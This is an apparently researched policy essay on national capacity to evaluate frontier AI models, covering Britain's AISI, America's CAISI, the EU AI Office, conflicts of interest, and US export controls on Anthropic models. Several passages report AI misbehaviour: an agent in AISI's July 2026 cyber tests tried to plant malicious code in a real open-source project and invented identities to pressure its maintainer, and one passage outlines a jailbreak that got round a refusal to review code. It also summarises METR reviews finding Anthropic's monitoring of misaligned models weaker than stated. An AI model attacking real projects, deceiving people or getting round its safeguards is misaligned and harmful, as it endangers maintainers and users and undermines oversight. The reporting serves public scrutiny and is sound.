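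The estimate is an informed guess. Several of the paper's authors work at METR and Apollo and know the field well, but they could easily have missed a small team in Seoul or Shanghai. The estimate also excludes testers inside AI companies. Outside assessors generally have far fewer staff than developers do, so including company testers would probably raise the total a lot, and the American share most.

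A broader definition gives a much larger number. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) cites a British government study that found 524 firms supplying AI assurance in 2024, with over 12,500 employees. Only 84 of the firms specialised in AI assurance. Assurance includes jobs such as checking a recruitment tool for bias, and most of it does not involve testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities.

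The leading non-profits tend to specialise. Apollo concentrates on deception, SecureBio on biological risks and Transluce on white-box evaluation. In December 2025 eight organisations based in the United States or Britain, including METR, SecureBio and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards.

Several other governments have institutes, including those of Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore, according to The Indian Express. The European Commission, Japan and Singapore belong to the international network of government institutes founded in 2024, and all three took part in joint testing announced in July 2025, so each presumably has at least some people who can do evaluations. But Brundage and colleagues give no headcount for any of these bodies. The finding that evaluators are mostly British and American therefore depends partly on which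 countries publish their numbers.

China is the hardest case to judge. Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese system that an outside body had tested before its release. Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, mentions third-party auditing in its risk framework, and Brundage and colleagues take this as a sign that such auditing is scarce in China rather than politically unwelcome. Foreign evaluators can't easily do this work instead, because Chinese law restricts sending important data abroad and American rules restrict Chinese access in the other direction. They can still test China's open-weight models, as AISI does.

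### Why America's government evaluator is smaller than Britain's

AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint, an Indian business newspaper. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. At The Indian Express's exchange rate, £66 million is about $88 million, nearly nine times CAISI's budget. Transformer puts the ratio at almost six, without showing the budgets behind it, and says that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. AISI's supporters also quote totals of £240 million and £360 million, but these seem to cover several years, so they are not comparable with CAISI's annual budget.

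The United States leads in AI models and computing power and has more AI researchers than any country except China, so it could staff a bigger institute. One reason it hasn't is that many of its experts work for companies and non-profits. OpenAI and Anthropic employ their own testers and have assessed each other's models. METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. American officials can ask these groups for advice, which may have made a large government team seem less necessary, but they can't direct the groups' staff.

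Political choices about funding also matter. Ten million dollars would pay about 50 people at the top of AISI's normal salary range, with nothing left for computing. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI would benefit from more money. A bill to establish the centre in law includes $20 million a year for it. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because he could not yet say exactly what it would need.

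CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that Chris Fall resigned in July after three months. The administration had pushed out his predecessor, Collin Burns, after four days. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and still had no permanent leader. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

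The quality of CAISI's staff does not seem to be the problem. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who formerly led model alignment work at OpenAI, and Transformer reports that many people rate the centre's technical talent among the strongest in Washington. Transformer also notes that developers' reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. This is only weak evidence about the two teams' ability, because the companies choose what to list, but it is consistent with a difference in size.

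### Why expertise gathers in a few places

Pay is the most obvious cause. Kratsios told Congress that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. Many of AISI's staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars. A smaller country has to compete with private companies and with AISI, which pays well for a government body and offers more interesting work than most.

The work is interesting largely because of the access to models. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Claude Mythos Preview for safety. By the end of 2025 its staff had tested more than 30 advanced models, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Developers have good reason to choose an experienced team because there is so little time for outside tests before a launch. This makes it hard for a new institute to get the access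 it needs to gain experience.

Anthropic's dealings with METR show how much access to a company's internal information can vary. Anthropic gave METR internal data so that it could assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions in METR's report, Anthropic refused to provide the full version. White (2026) explained in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers, and accepted that leaving them out made METR's work hard to verify. An American non-profit therefore has information about the pace of AI development that a British parliamentary committee can't get.

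Open-weight models partly solve this problem, since a new team can practise on them freely. But the team would still get no experience of testing a closed model under deadline, or of negotiating with the company that owns it.

People also learn much of this work by doing it. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and universities produced only one on their own, so engineers who want to understand how developers train such models usually have to work for a company. Experience is also scarce among auditors. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* cites a 2022 survey in which only 37% of self-described algorithmic auditors had ever taken part in an audit. Brundage and colleagues want formal training and accreditation, and they want newcomers to learn from experienced auditors on teams drawn from several organisations.

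Migration then moves trained people towards the existing centres. India has the second-largest group of AI authors and inventors in Stanford HAI's data but also the largest net loss through migration. Canada and Germany also have net losses. The United States had the largest net gain in 2025, followed by Britain. Xander Davies, the American who leads AISI's red team, joined it after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

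The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and 2025, and by 80% in the last year of that period alone. These figures cover AI authors and inventors in general, and evaluators might move differently. The decline may make recruitment easier for other governments, though people who stay in their home countries won't necessarily become evaluators.

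New teams also seem to form near existing ones. AISI's senior staff include people from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, both close to its London office. The AI Evaluator Forum's membership fits this pattern too, but it is weaker evidence because groups that already know one another are likely to found a forum together.

These causes reinforce one another, so it is hard to say how much each contributes. But Britain built a larger state evaluator than the United States despite having far fewer frontier developers. This suggests that a government with enough money and good access can overcome many of the disadvantages.

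### How Britain hired its evaluators

AISI began with unusually direct support from the prime minister. In 2023 Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street, and he recalled them saying that AI was advancing faster than even they had expected. He announced the institute that November.

The AI Security Institute recruits under special arrangements and describes "a unique structure within the government" that lets it operate like a startup. This is most visible in pay. Staff below the senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but far below what AI companies offer. The institute makes up some of the difference with computing power, early access to models and the chance to influence government.

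The institute's staff came from AI companies, universities and the intelligence agencies. Its leadership is similarly mixed. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, also became the prime minister's AI adviser, and Adam Beaumont, who became interim director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. With these connections, the institute can get its findings to ministers and intelligence officials quickly, which probably also helps it recruit.

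Some employees describe their time at AISI as a "tour of duty", and Kratsios used the same phrase about the people he wants at CAISI. Short stays make it easier to recruit people who would not accept a civil servant's salary for a whole career. But if the average tour lasted two years, an institute would have to replace half its staff every year, and many of those who left would presumably go to the companies whose models they had been testing.

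Other governments could copy much of this. Higher pay and a flexible structure require only a political decision, though relationships with developers would take longer to build. Leung travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own AI security centre the following year.

### When staff move between companies and the state

Hiring from AI companies creates conflicts of interest. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that he sold his stake after joining, and that Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to possibly $900 billion. The sale ended his financial conflict, at great cost to him, but could not remove personal loyalties. A less wealthy candidate might have refused the job on those terms.

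The Trump administration removed Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. Straight Arrow News attributes the removal to his ties to the company, while Transformer attributes it partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. A government that excludes everyone with such ties will lose many of the people best able to evaluate AI.

A move in the other direction, from government to an AI company, caused a dispute in Britain in September 2026. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. On 2 September it became public that Anthropic had appointed him to a global lobbying role. He planned to keep the ARIA post. ARIA, unlike AISI, does not evaluate frontier models for the government, but an evaluator who held two such posts would raise much the same problem.

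The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter sent two days later, put four questions about this to the AI minister. Dame Chi Onwurah, the committee's chair, asked:

- what safeguards protected confidence in ARIA's independence
- what assessment of the conflict officials had made before letting Clifford keep the post
- what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic
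- whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal, meaning that the person takes no part in certain decisions

Clifford resigned on 6 September. Onwurah welcomed the resignation but said important questions remained, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. In *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee asked for the official assessments to be published and asked whether the government would review its rules on moves between senior public roles and large technology companies.

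The science minister, McDonald, replied to Onwurah on 18 September (McDonald, 2026). Officials had learned of Clifford's plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards with him in August, including recusal from decisions that could benefit Anthropic and limits on the use of information from ARIA. Clifford would stay on until 6 November under a longer list of conditions. During that time, ARIA could not agree partnerships with Anthropic, Clifford could not use his post to support Anthropic's fundraising or public profile, and ARIA had to report to the ministry every fortnight on how it was applying the safeguards.

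The ban on partnerships was the strongest of these conditions because outsiders could check it. Other conditions relied on Clifford to notice and declare a problem. The letter described how officials had assessed the conflict but did not include the assessment, and it did not say what kind of conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve. McDonald had asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's procedures. This was narrower than the review of moves into technology companies that the Business and Trade Committee had raised.

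Recusal would probably work less well at AISI than at ARIA. ARIA funds research in many fields, though much of it involves AI, while AISI tests models from a handful of companies. An evaluator who had to avoid Anthropic's models would miss a large part of the institute's work. Information is also harder to protect at AISI, because an evaluator who leaves for a developer may know secret test tasks and the weaknesses of rival companies' safeguards. The institute could replace any tasks that person had seen, but one task, Zero Energy, took five months to build.

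Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and auditing in either direction. Such periods would make recruitment harder in a field this small. A year's wait before joining a developer would make a two-year tour at AISI much less attractive unless the government paid for that year, and a year's wait before joining AISI would keep people out while their knowledge of the newest models went out of date. New requirements for outside audits will make these people even scarcer. A shorter wait with a permanent ban on evaluating a former employer might be a reasonable compromise, but it would work only if the institute had enough other staff to do those evaluations.

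## What can a government not do without its own evaluators?

A government without evaluators can still pass laws, buy AI systems and read whatever companies and foreign institutes publish. But it mostly can't check whether a company's reassurance is true, or answer a question that nobody else has asked. Published results are good enough for some tasks and nearly useless for others, and the tasks where they are least useful are not always the ones that need the most specialised staff.

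### Setting thresholds and checking company claims

A risk threshold is the level of capability or danger at which a government or company has decided to act. Governments can set some thresholds without testing anything. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act presumed that a general-purpose model posed a systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, and an official can apply that rule with one figure from the developer. But training compute is a crude guide to what a model can do, especially now that its performance depends so much on how many tokens it can use on a task.

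A threshold based on capability, such as being able to take over a company network, is closer to what governments worry about. But someone has to choose the tasks, the token budget and the number of attempts, and those choices can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. A government without evaluators could copy AISI's published choices, but it would also be copying British assumptions about who the attackers are and what they want. That is probably acceptable for a rough threshold used to decide when officials should look more closely, but much less acceptable for one used to take a product off the market.

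People can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when the developer wrote the threshold itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI will take over and speed up AI research. Anthropic gave the reviewers a private version of its August 2026 risk report and much other unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The reviewers also interviewed staff and worked with internal data for about 11 weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.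 Anthropic redacted more detailed estimates from the published review.

An earlier METR review shows how much careful reading can establish without testing. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR found that the evidence in the company's report did not support this conclusion. The argument relied on a survey of how people used the model, which had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and that nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

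METR had some unpublished material, but a government with a good statistician could probably have made several of the same criticisms of the survey and seen that its argument was weak. It could not have run the tests, so it would have had no way to find out whether the conclusion was true.

### Buying AI and responding to incidents

A ministry that wants an AI system to sort benefit claims needs to know how the system performs on the ministry's own claims, in its own languages and connected to its own databases. Foreign institutes have no reason to test this, so published results are a poor substitute for its own test. The ministry often already has old cases with known outcomes and staff who can recognise a bad decision, which are most of what it needs. It also needs a few competent engineers to set up the test, but not a cyber range.

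The problem is harder for armed forces. Rudra Chaudhuri, vice president of the Indian think-tank initiative Global Innovation Square, wrote in Hindustan Times in September 2026 that Indian officers often ask how they would know whether a model suits them. The military is considering AI for everything from payroll to targeting, and Chaudhuri argues that the seller should not be the only one to vet a system that may inform decisions about using force. A payroll system is much like any other government purchase, but a targeting system needs secret test data and testers who try to deceive it as an enemy would. No foreign institute will publish the results of those tests.

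Published results also come too late in an emergency. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that he wanted the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, to use its powers more actively.

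The EU would have found out sooner if companies had been required to report incidents quickly, but more evaluators would not have helped with that. Evaluators become necessary once the report arrives, when ministers want to know whether other models on sale would behave the same way and whether the company's fix works. The company will have answers to both questions, but it has an interest in reassuring ministers. A friendly foreign institute may know more, though in a crisis it will be busy with its own government's questions.

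### The EU has the legal power and a small team

A government can rely least on other people's evaluation results when it enforces the law, because a company facing a large fine will challenge the evidence. In the EU, the best case to look at, the rules for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

The AI Office now has four main powers over these providers:

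- Article 91 of the Act lets it demand documents and other information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and require access for that purpose.
- Article 93 lets it order corrective measures, which can include taking the model off the market.
- Article 101 lets it impose fines, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

AISI and CAISI have none of these powers. The Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf, so the office need not employ every tester. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model.

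On 29 August the office sent its first formal requests for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides into two groups. One group went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks. The other asked providers about security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission has not named the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, has reportedly confirmed that they include developers of some of the most advanced models. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the office can then evaluate the model itself.

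An official with legal training can see that a company has failed to publish a summary. Judging a company's answers about safety takes evaluators, because the company may send a long account of an external test that used a small token budget and a poor scaffold. The office therefore needs technical staff well before it runs any tests itself, because without someone who can recognise a weak test, it cannot tell whether an answer is sufficient or decide whether to use Article 92.

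Counts of the EU AI Office's evaluators differ slightly. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who put the office's total staff at 145 people in six teams, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the evaluation unit. AISI, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, but even if all of them went to the safety team, it would have only 76 people.

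The office can also call on outside advisers. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the office has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser and that a panel of 60 independent experts has held its first meeting. Such a panel could be very useful for criticising a company's methods, but somebody would still have to build the test environment, run the model and read the records.

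Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the office should concentrate its staff on the few providers with the most capable models. This seems right, because perhaps half a dozen companies matter most for the risks in question, and a team of 38 could get to know each of them fairly well. The team could not also check every smaller provider, but most of those checks are about paperwork.

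The office can partly make up for its lack of staff by using the law to make companies produce better evidence. Most large developers have signed the EU's voluntary code on how to comply, though Meta has not and X signed only the safety and security chapter. A contested case would test the office's capacity much more. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Restricting an American frontier model would meet at least as much resistance, and the Commission would be in a weak position if its case depended on a test that the company's engineers could show was flawed.

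### Germany and India are starting late

Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI security institute, DE-AISI. The idea had gained attention during a public debate over whether criminals could use Claude Mythos to attack German banks. The institute will analyse the capabilities and risks of advanced models and work with other countries on common standards. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) reports that the government had still left much undecided in September. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken were competing to host the institute. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wanted it to study only the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty, and to stay out of regulation. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence wanted it to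 cover privacy, employment, healthcare and policing as well.

A broad remit would be a mistake for a new institute with few staff, at least at the start. Testing a hiring tool has little in common with testing a model's ability to attack a bank, and other German bodies can test hiring tools.

Wählisch is more concerned about what happens after a test if DE-AISI finds something serious, including who can order the company to fix it and when DE-AISI must tell the Federal Office for Information Security or the public. AISI can't make companies change anything. Germany is in a better position because the AI Office can already order corrections. DE-AISI could do some of the testing that the AI Office lacks the staff for, if the two agree early on what evidence the AI Office would accept.

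Wählisch also warns that a new institute can itself cause harm. In the worst case during AISI's July 2026 cyber tests, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI was not actively monitoring the agent. If the most experienced state evaluator can make this mistake, a team in its first year can too, so Germany should fund containment before it attempts ambitious tests.

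India announced its AI safety institute in January 2025, as a hub in the electronics and IT ministry with spokes in companies and research institutions. The ministry advertised for a director sixteen months later, in May 2026. India often appears on lists of countries with such institutes, but Chaudhuri wrote in September that no Indian body was dedicated solely to testing models for Indian users. The number of institutes is therefore a poor measure of the number of evaluators. India has one of the largest groups of AI researchers in the world, so it probably has many people who could learn to evaluate models, but it has been slow to create an organisation to employ them.

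### Whether a country without an institute must take others' rules

Chaudhuri's broadest argument is that India risks becoming a "rule-taker". Standards for AI are emerging from Pax Silica, a technology initiative led by the United States, from the UN's new dialogue on AI governance, from the Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization and perhaps from the frontier companies. India takes part in most of the government forums, but he thinks it will have little influence in them unless it brings evidence.

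A large market can partly make up for a lack of evaluators. The EU wrote the most detailed AI law in the world before it had a team that could test a frontier model, and American companies that want European customers have to follow it. India, also one of the largest markets for AI, could set conditions for selling there without running a single evaluation, but smaller countries could not do the same.

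Chaudhuri's argument is stronger for the technical details that make a rule strict or lenient. Suppose negotiators are deciding how to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests, and the draft calls for tests in English only. An Indian delegation could object on principle, but it would be more persuasive if it could show the same model refusing in English and complying in Hindi. Published results might help the delegation notice the omission, but they wouldn't provide that evidence, because it is objecting that nobody else has run the test in Hindi.

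Much of this evidence takes little time or money to gather. A university department could run a larger and better version of Gaikwad's six-language experiment in a few months. India could therefore influence a standard on language without a full institute, but it would need one to argue about how large a token budget a cyber test should have, or what score should delay a release, because the other side would have years of results. A country without evaluators can refuse standards on these questions but will struggle to improve them.

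Chaudhuri also thinks that an institute would make India the first trusted country in the Global South able to set benchmarks that matter to developing countries. India may have little time to become the first, since Wählisch lists Kenya among the countries that already have an institute.

### An assessment of 24 countries

The widest recent comparison of governments is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 by the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the work, and most of the writing group came from Chinese institutions.

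The group scored 24 countries on 22 indicators in six dimensions, using public information up to 31 August 2026. Thirteen were high-income, eight were upper-middle-income and three had lower incomes. The group gave each country a tier for each indicator, and the top two tiers mean the country has "relatively stable arrangements".

| Dimension | Share of scores in the top two tiers | Weakest indicator | Countries in the top two tiers for it |
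|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and capacity to implement | 7 of 24 |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Registering AI systems, auditing activity and detecting anomalies | 6 of 24 |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border notification and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Reporting of incidents and near misses | 6 of 24 |
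| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Risk mitigation and control of deployment | 5 of 24 |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Data, supply chains and open-source software | 5 of 24 |

Governments seem to have found it easier to write rules than to acquire people who can check them. Sixteen countries had stable arrangements for setting and updating standards. Eleven had them for safety research and risk modelling, and at most nine (fewer than 40%) had them for adversarial testing and safety audits. The writing group attributes the slow progress on research and testing to the need for specialist teams, accumulated tools and steady investment. High-income countries did better overall. The three poorest countries were particularly weak in technical evaluation, but with only three in the group, each country shifts the result for any indicator by 33 percentage points.

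Even the count of nine countries may be too high. If most of the world's frontier evaluators work in Britain and the United States, several of the nine must have very small teams or have earned their scores for broader work, since the indicator also covers audits and tests of whole systems. The monitoring scores look generous as well. Sixteen countries supposedly had stable arrangements for identifying risk signals, but only six had them for reporting incidents, and a government would probably notice few risks if nobody had to report them.

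Some of this follows from scoring public documents. A government can publish a strategy, announce an institute and join an international body, all on the public record, before it hires anyone who can run a test. Secret testing leaves no public record, so the method could also underrate a country whose intelligence agencies test models. And documents can show that an arrangement exists, but not whether it would catch a dangerous model. The World Internet Conference warns against reading the assessment as a ranking or a judgment of any country's capacity. The assessment is better evidence of what governments as a group have neglected than of how any one of them would cope.

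### The case for relying on foreign results

A finance ministry in a small country could reasonably ask why it should pay for evaluators. A closed model is much the same product wherever people use it, so if AISI shows that one can take over a simulated company network, repeating the test elsewhere would add little. There are also very few evaluators, so each new institute would compete for them with existing ones, and might end up with a weak team while weakening a good one. The same money could pay for tests in local languages, hospitals and benefit offices, which no foreign institute will do. Most of the questions Indian officials ask in a Hindustan Times report are of this kind, such as whether a model works in Indian languages and contexts.

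This argument is strong for findings of danger. Evidence that a model succeeded at an attack is relatively easy to check, and the advice that follows from it, such as patching faster, is useful everywhere. Findings of safety need more scrutiny, because a country that acts on a mistaken reassurance from AISI may be exposed to an attack, while one that acts on a mistaken warning wastes some effort.

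*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), written for METR, examines Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Misalignment here means that Anthropic's models pursue aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers read the company's internal report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

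An official who had only the public report would have overrated the monitoring, however carefully they read it, because the report lacked the relevant evidence.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, so a government that had simply believed Anthropic would have reached the same conclusion. But the reviewers based that judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This matters because limited capability is only a temporary protection. A government that trusted the safeguards might expect the next model to be safe too, while one that understood the review would want to reassess the risk whenever capabilities rose.

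Supporters of relying on foreign results can fairly reply that METR published all this, so any government could read the review for free and learn that Anthropic's monitoring deserved less trust. In that sense the foreign evaluator did its job, and a second team in Berlin or Delhi might have added nothing.

Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company made no redactions and that none of their conclusions changed. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Even an unused veto is a problem for a government that relies on such reviews, because it sees only the ones the company allowed.

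Anthropic has since offered evaluators better terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. The company is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It explained that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. These reasons are sensible, but they mean the public evidence will remain incomplete and most governments will depend on evaluators the company has chosen to admit.

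A small country is probably right to rely on foreign findings about dangerous capabilities and spend its own money on local uses. A government that has to enforce a law, or decide for itself whether a company has its models under control, needs both its own evaluators and access to information that companies don't publish. A German evaluator with only the public version of Anthropic's report would have missed the same examples as everybody else. Article 91 lets the AI Office demand information relevant to a provider's safety obligations, which might well include the internal version. The office's 38 safety staff would then have to judge what the examples meant.

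## Who decides whether a government may test a model built abroad?

A government can't test a closed model before release unless the developer supplies it, however skilled the government's evaluators are. The developer's home government can also obstruct access, as the United States did in 2026. AISI's access to American models is voluntary, meaning that developers can legally refuse it, and in September 2026 AISI lost some of that access.

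### Britain has to ask

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it relies on developers' goodwill and that changing this would take legislation. Ministers have shown little interest in legislating. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. A medical regulator, for example, would look at a diagnostic tool used in hospitals, but nobody would gain a right to examine the underlying model before release.

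Voluntary access also gives AISI no say in whether a model is released after testing. In a June 2026 House of Lords debate (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), one member said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, before their launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The member wanted AISI to have the power to delay or prevent a dangerous launch. The minister did not dispute the account, but replied that the government had advised companies on their defences and that regulators in each sector were best placed to handle the risks.

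Parliament can't easily tell how well the arrangement is working. In January 2026 the AI minister was asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access as Google DeepMind had for Gemini 3. The minister declined to say, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a company may not want rivals to know that it has a model ready. But it means a company could stop cooperating without MPs finding out.

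### From early access to export controls

In April 2026 the arrangement worked about as well as it could. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, AISI was the only foreign government body with access to Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Two days later, UK ministers told business leaders in an open letter that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model AISI had assessed before, and that frontier capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. British companies therefore got a warning based on their own government's test and did not have to rely only on the claims of Anthropic, which had a product to promote.

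The US government was already trying to limit who could use Anthropic's Mythos model. White House officials rejected, on security grounds, the company's plan to give several dozen more companies and organisations access, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*. In early June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the order provides for the US government to preview the most capable models before any other "trusted partner" sees them. Companies take part voluntarily, and the threshold for which models the order covers is classified.

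On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A member of the House of Lords said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply. The company withdrew both models from all its customers, including Americans, presumably because it could not check everyone's nationality in that time.

The controls followed a dispute over a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, publicly described the research behind the dispute, which Anthropic had asked her to assess. The researchers gave the models code with known flaws and code in which they had planted new ones. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues. When the researchers asked the models to fix the code instead, they got output that they could turn, by hand in several steps, into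 scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the models worse at fixing bugs.

She and 41 others also signed an open letter against the controls. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reports their argument that other models, including a Chinese one, had comparable abilities, so the controls took good tools from defenders and did little to hinder attackers. Some signatories use these models in their work and might have wanted them back for that reason alone. But if comparable models were on sale, withdrawing two could not have protected anyone for long. One member of the Lords defended the American decision, saying that the US government had acted urgently on a security flaw with the legislation it had, and that American companies had lost the models too.

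The United States lifted the controls on 30 June and access resumed on 1 July. Anthropic could release Fable 5 widely, but could restore Mythos 5 only to a limited group of approved American organisations, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The controls came too late to stop Britain's AISI from testing both models before their release. They also didn't shut AISI out for long. It was testing Mythos 5 again in July, when the model attacked a real open-source project.

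In the same weeks, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the US government's request. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited both episodes in its 7 July report, *Science diplomacy* (2026), and concluded that Britain "may not be able to count on its allies" for technologies that matter to its economy and security. According to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026), the committee also complained that the government had no coherent strategy for using science partnerships and had not clearly identified its priority partners in AI. Onwurah, the committee's chair, warned that without sovereign capabilities in critical areas, Britain's access could be "cut off at the whim of its partners". Less than two months later, AISI lost access to a new model.

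### Mythos 5.1 and the White House's request

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. This was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials told the Financial Times they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies.

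The officials may have blamed the wrong party. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Stan (2026) adds in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. Anthropic wrote when it launched Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to expand access to more partners at home and abroad, which suggests that Washington already had a say. But nobody has shown that the request caused the decision on Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic declined to comment.

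A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, at about the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Either American reviewers had finished with Astra early enough to give AISI access, or the government had not applied the policy evenly.

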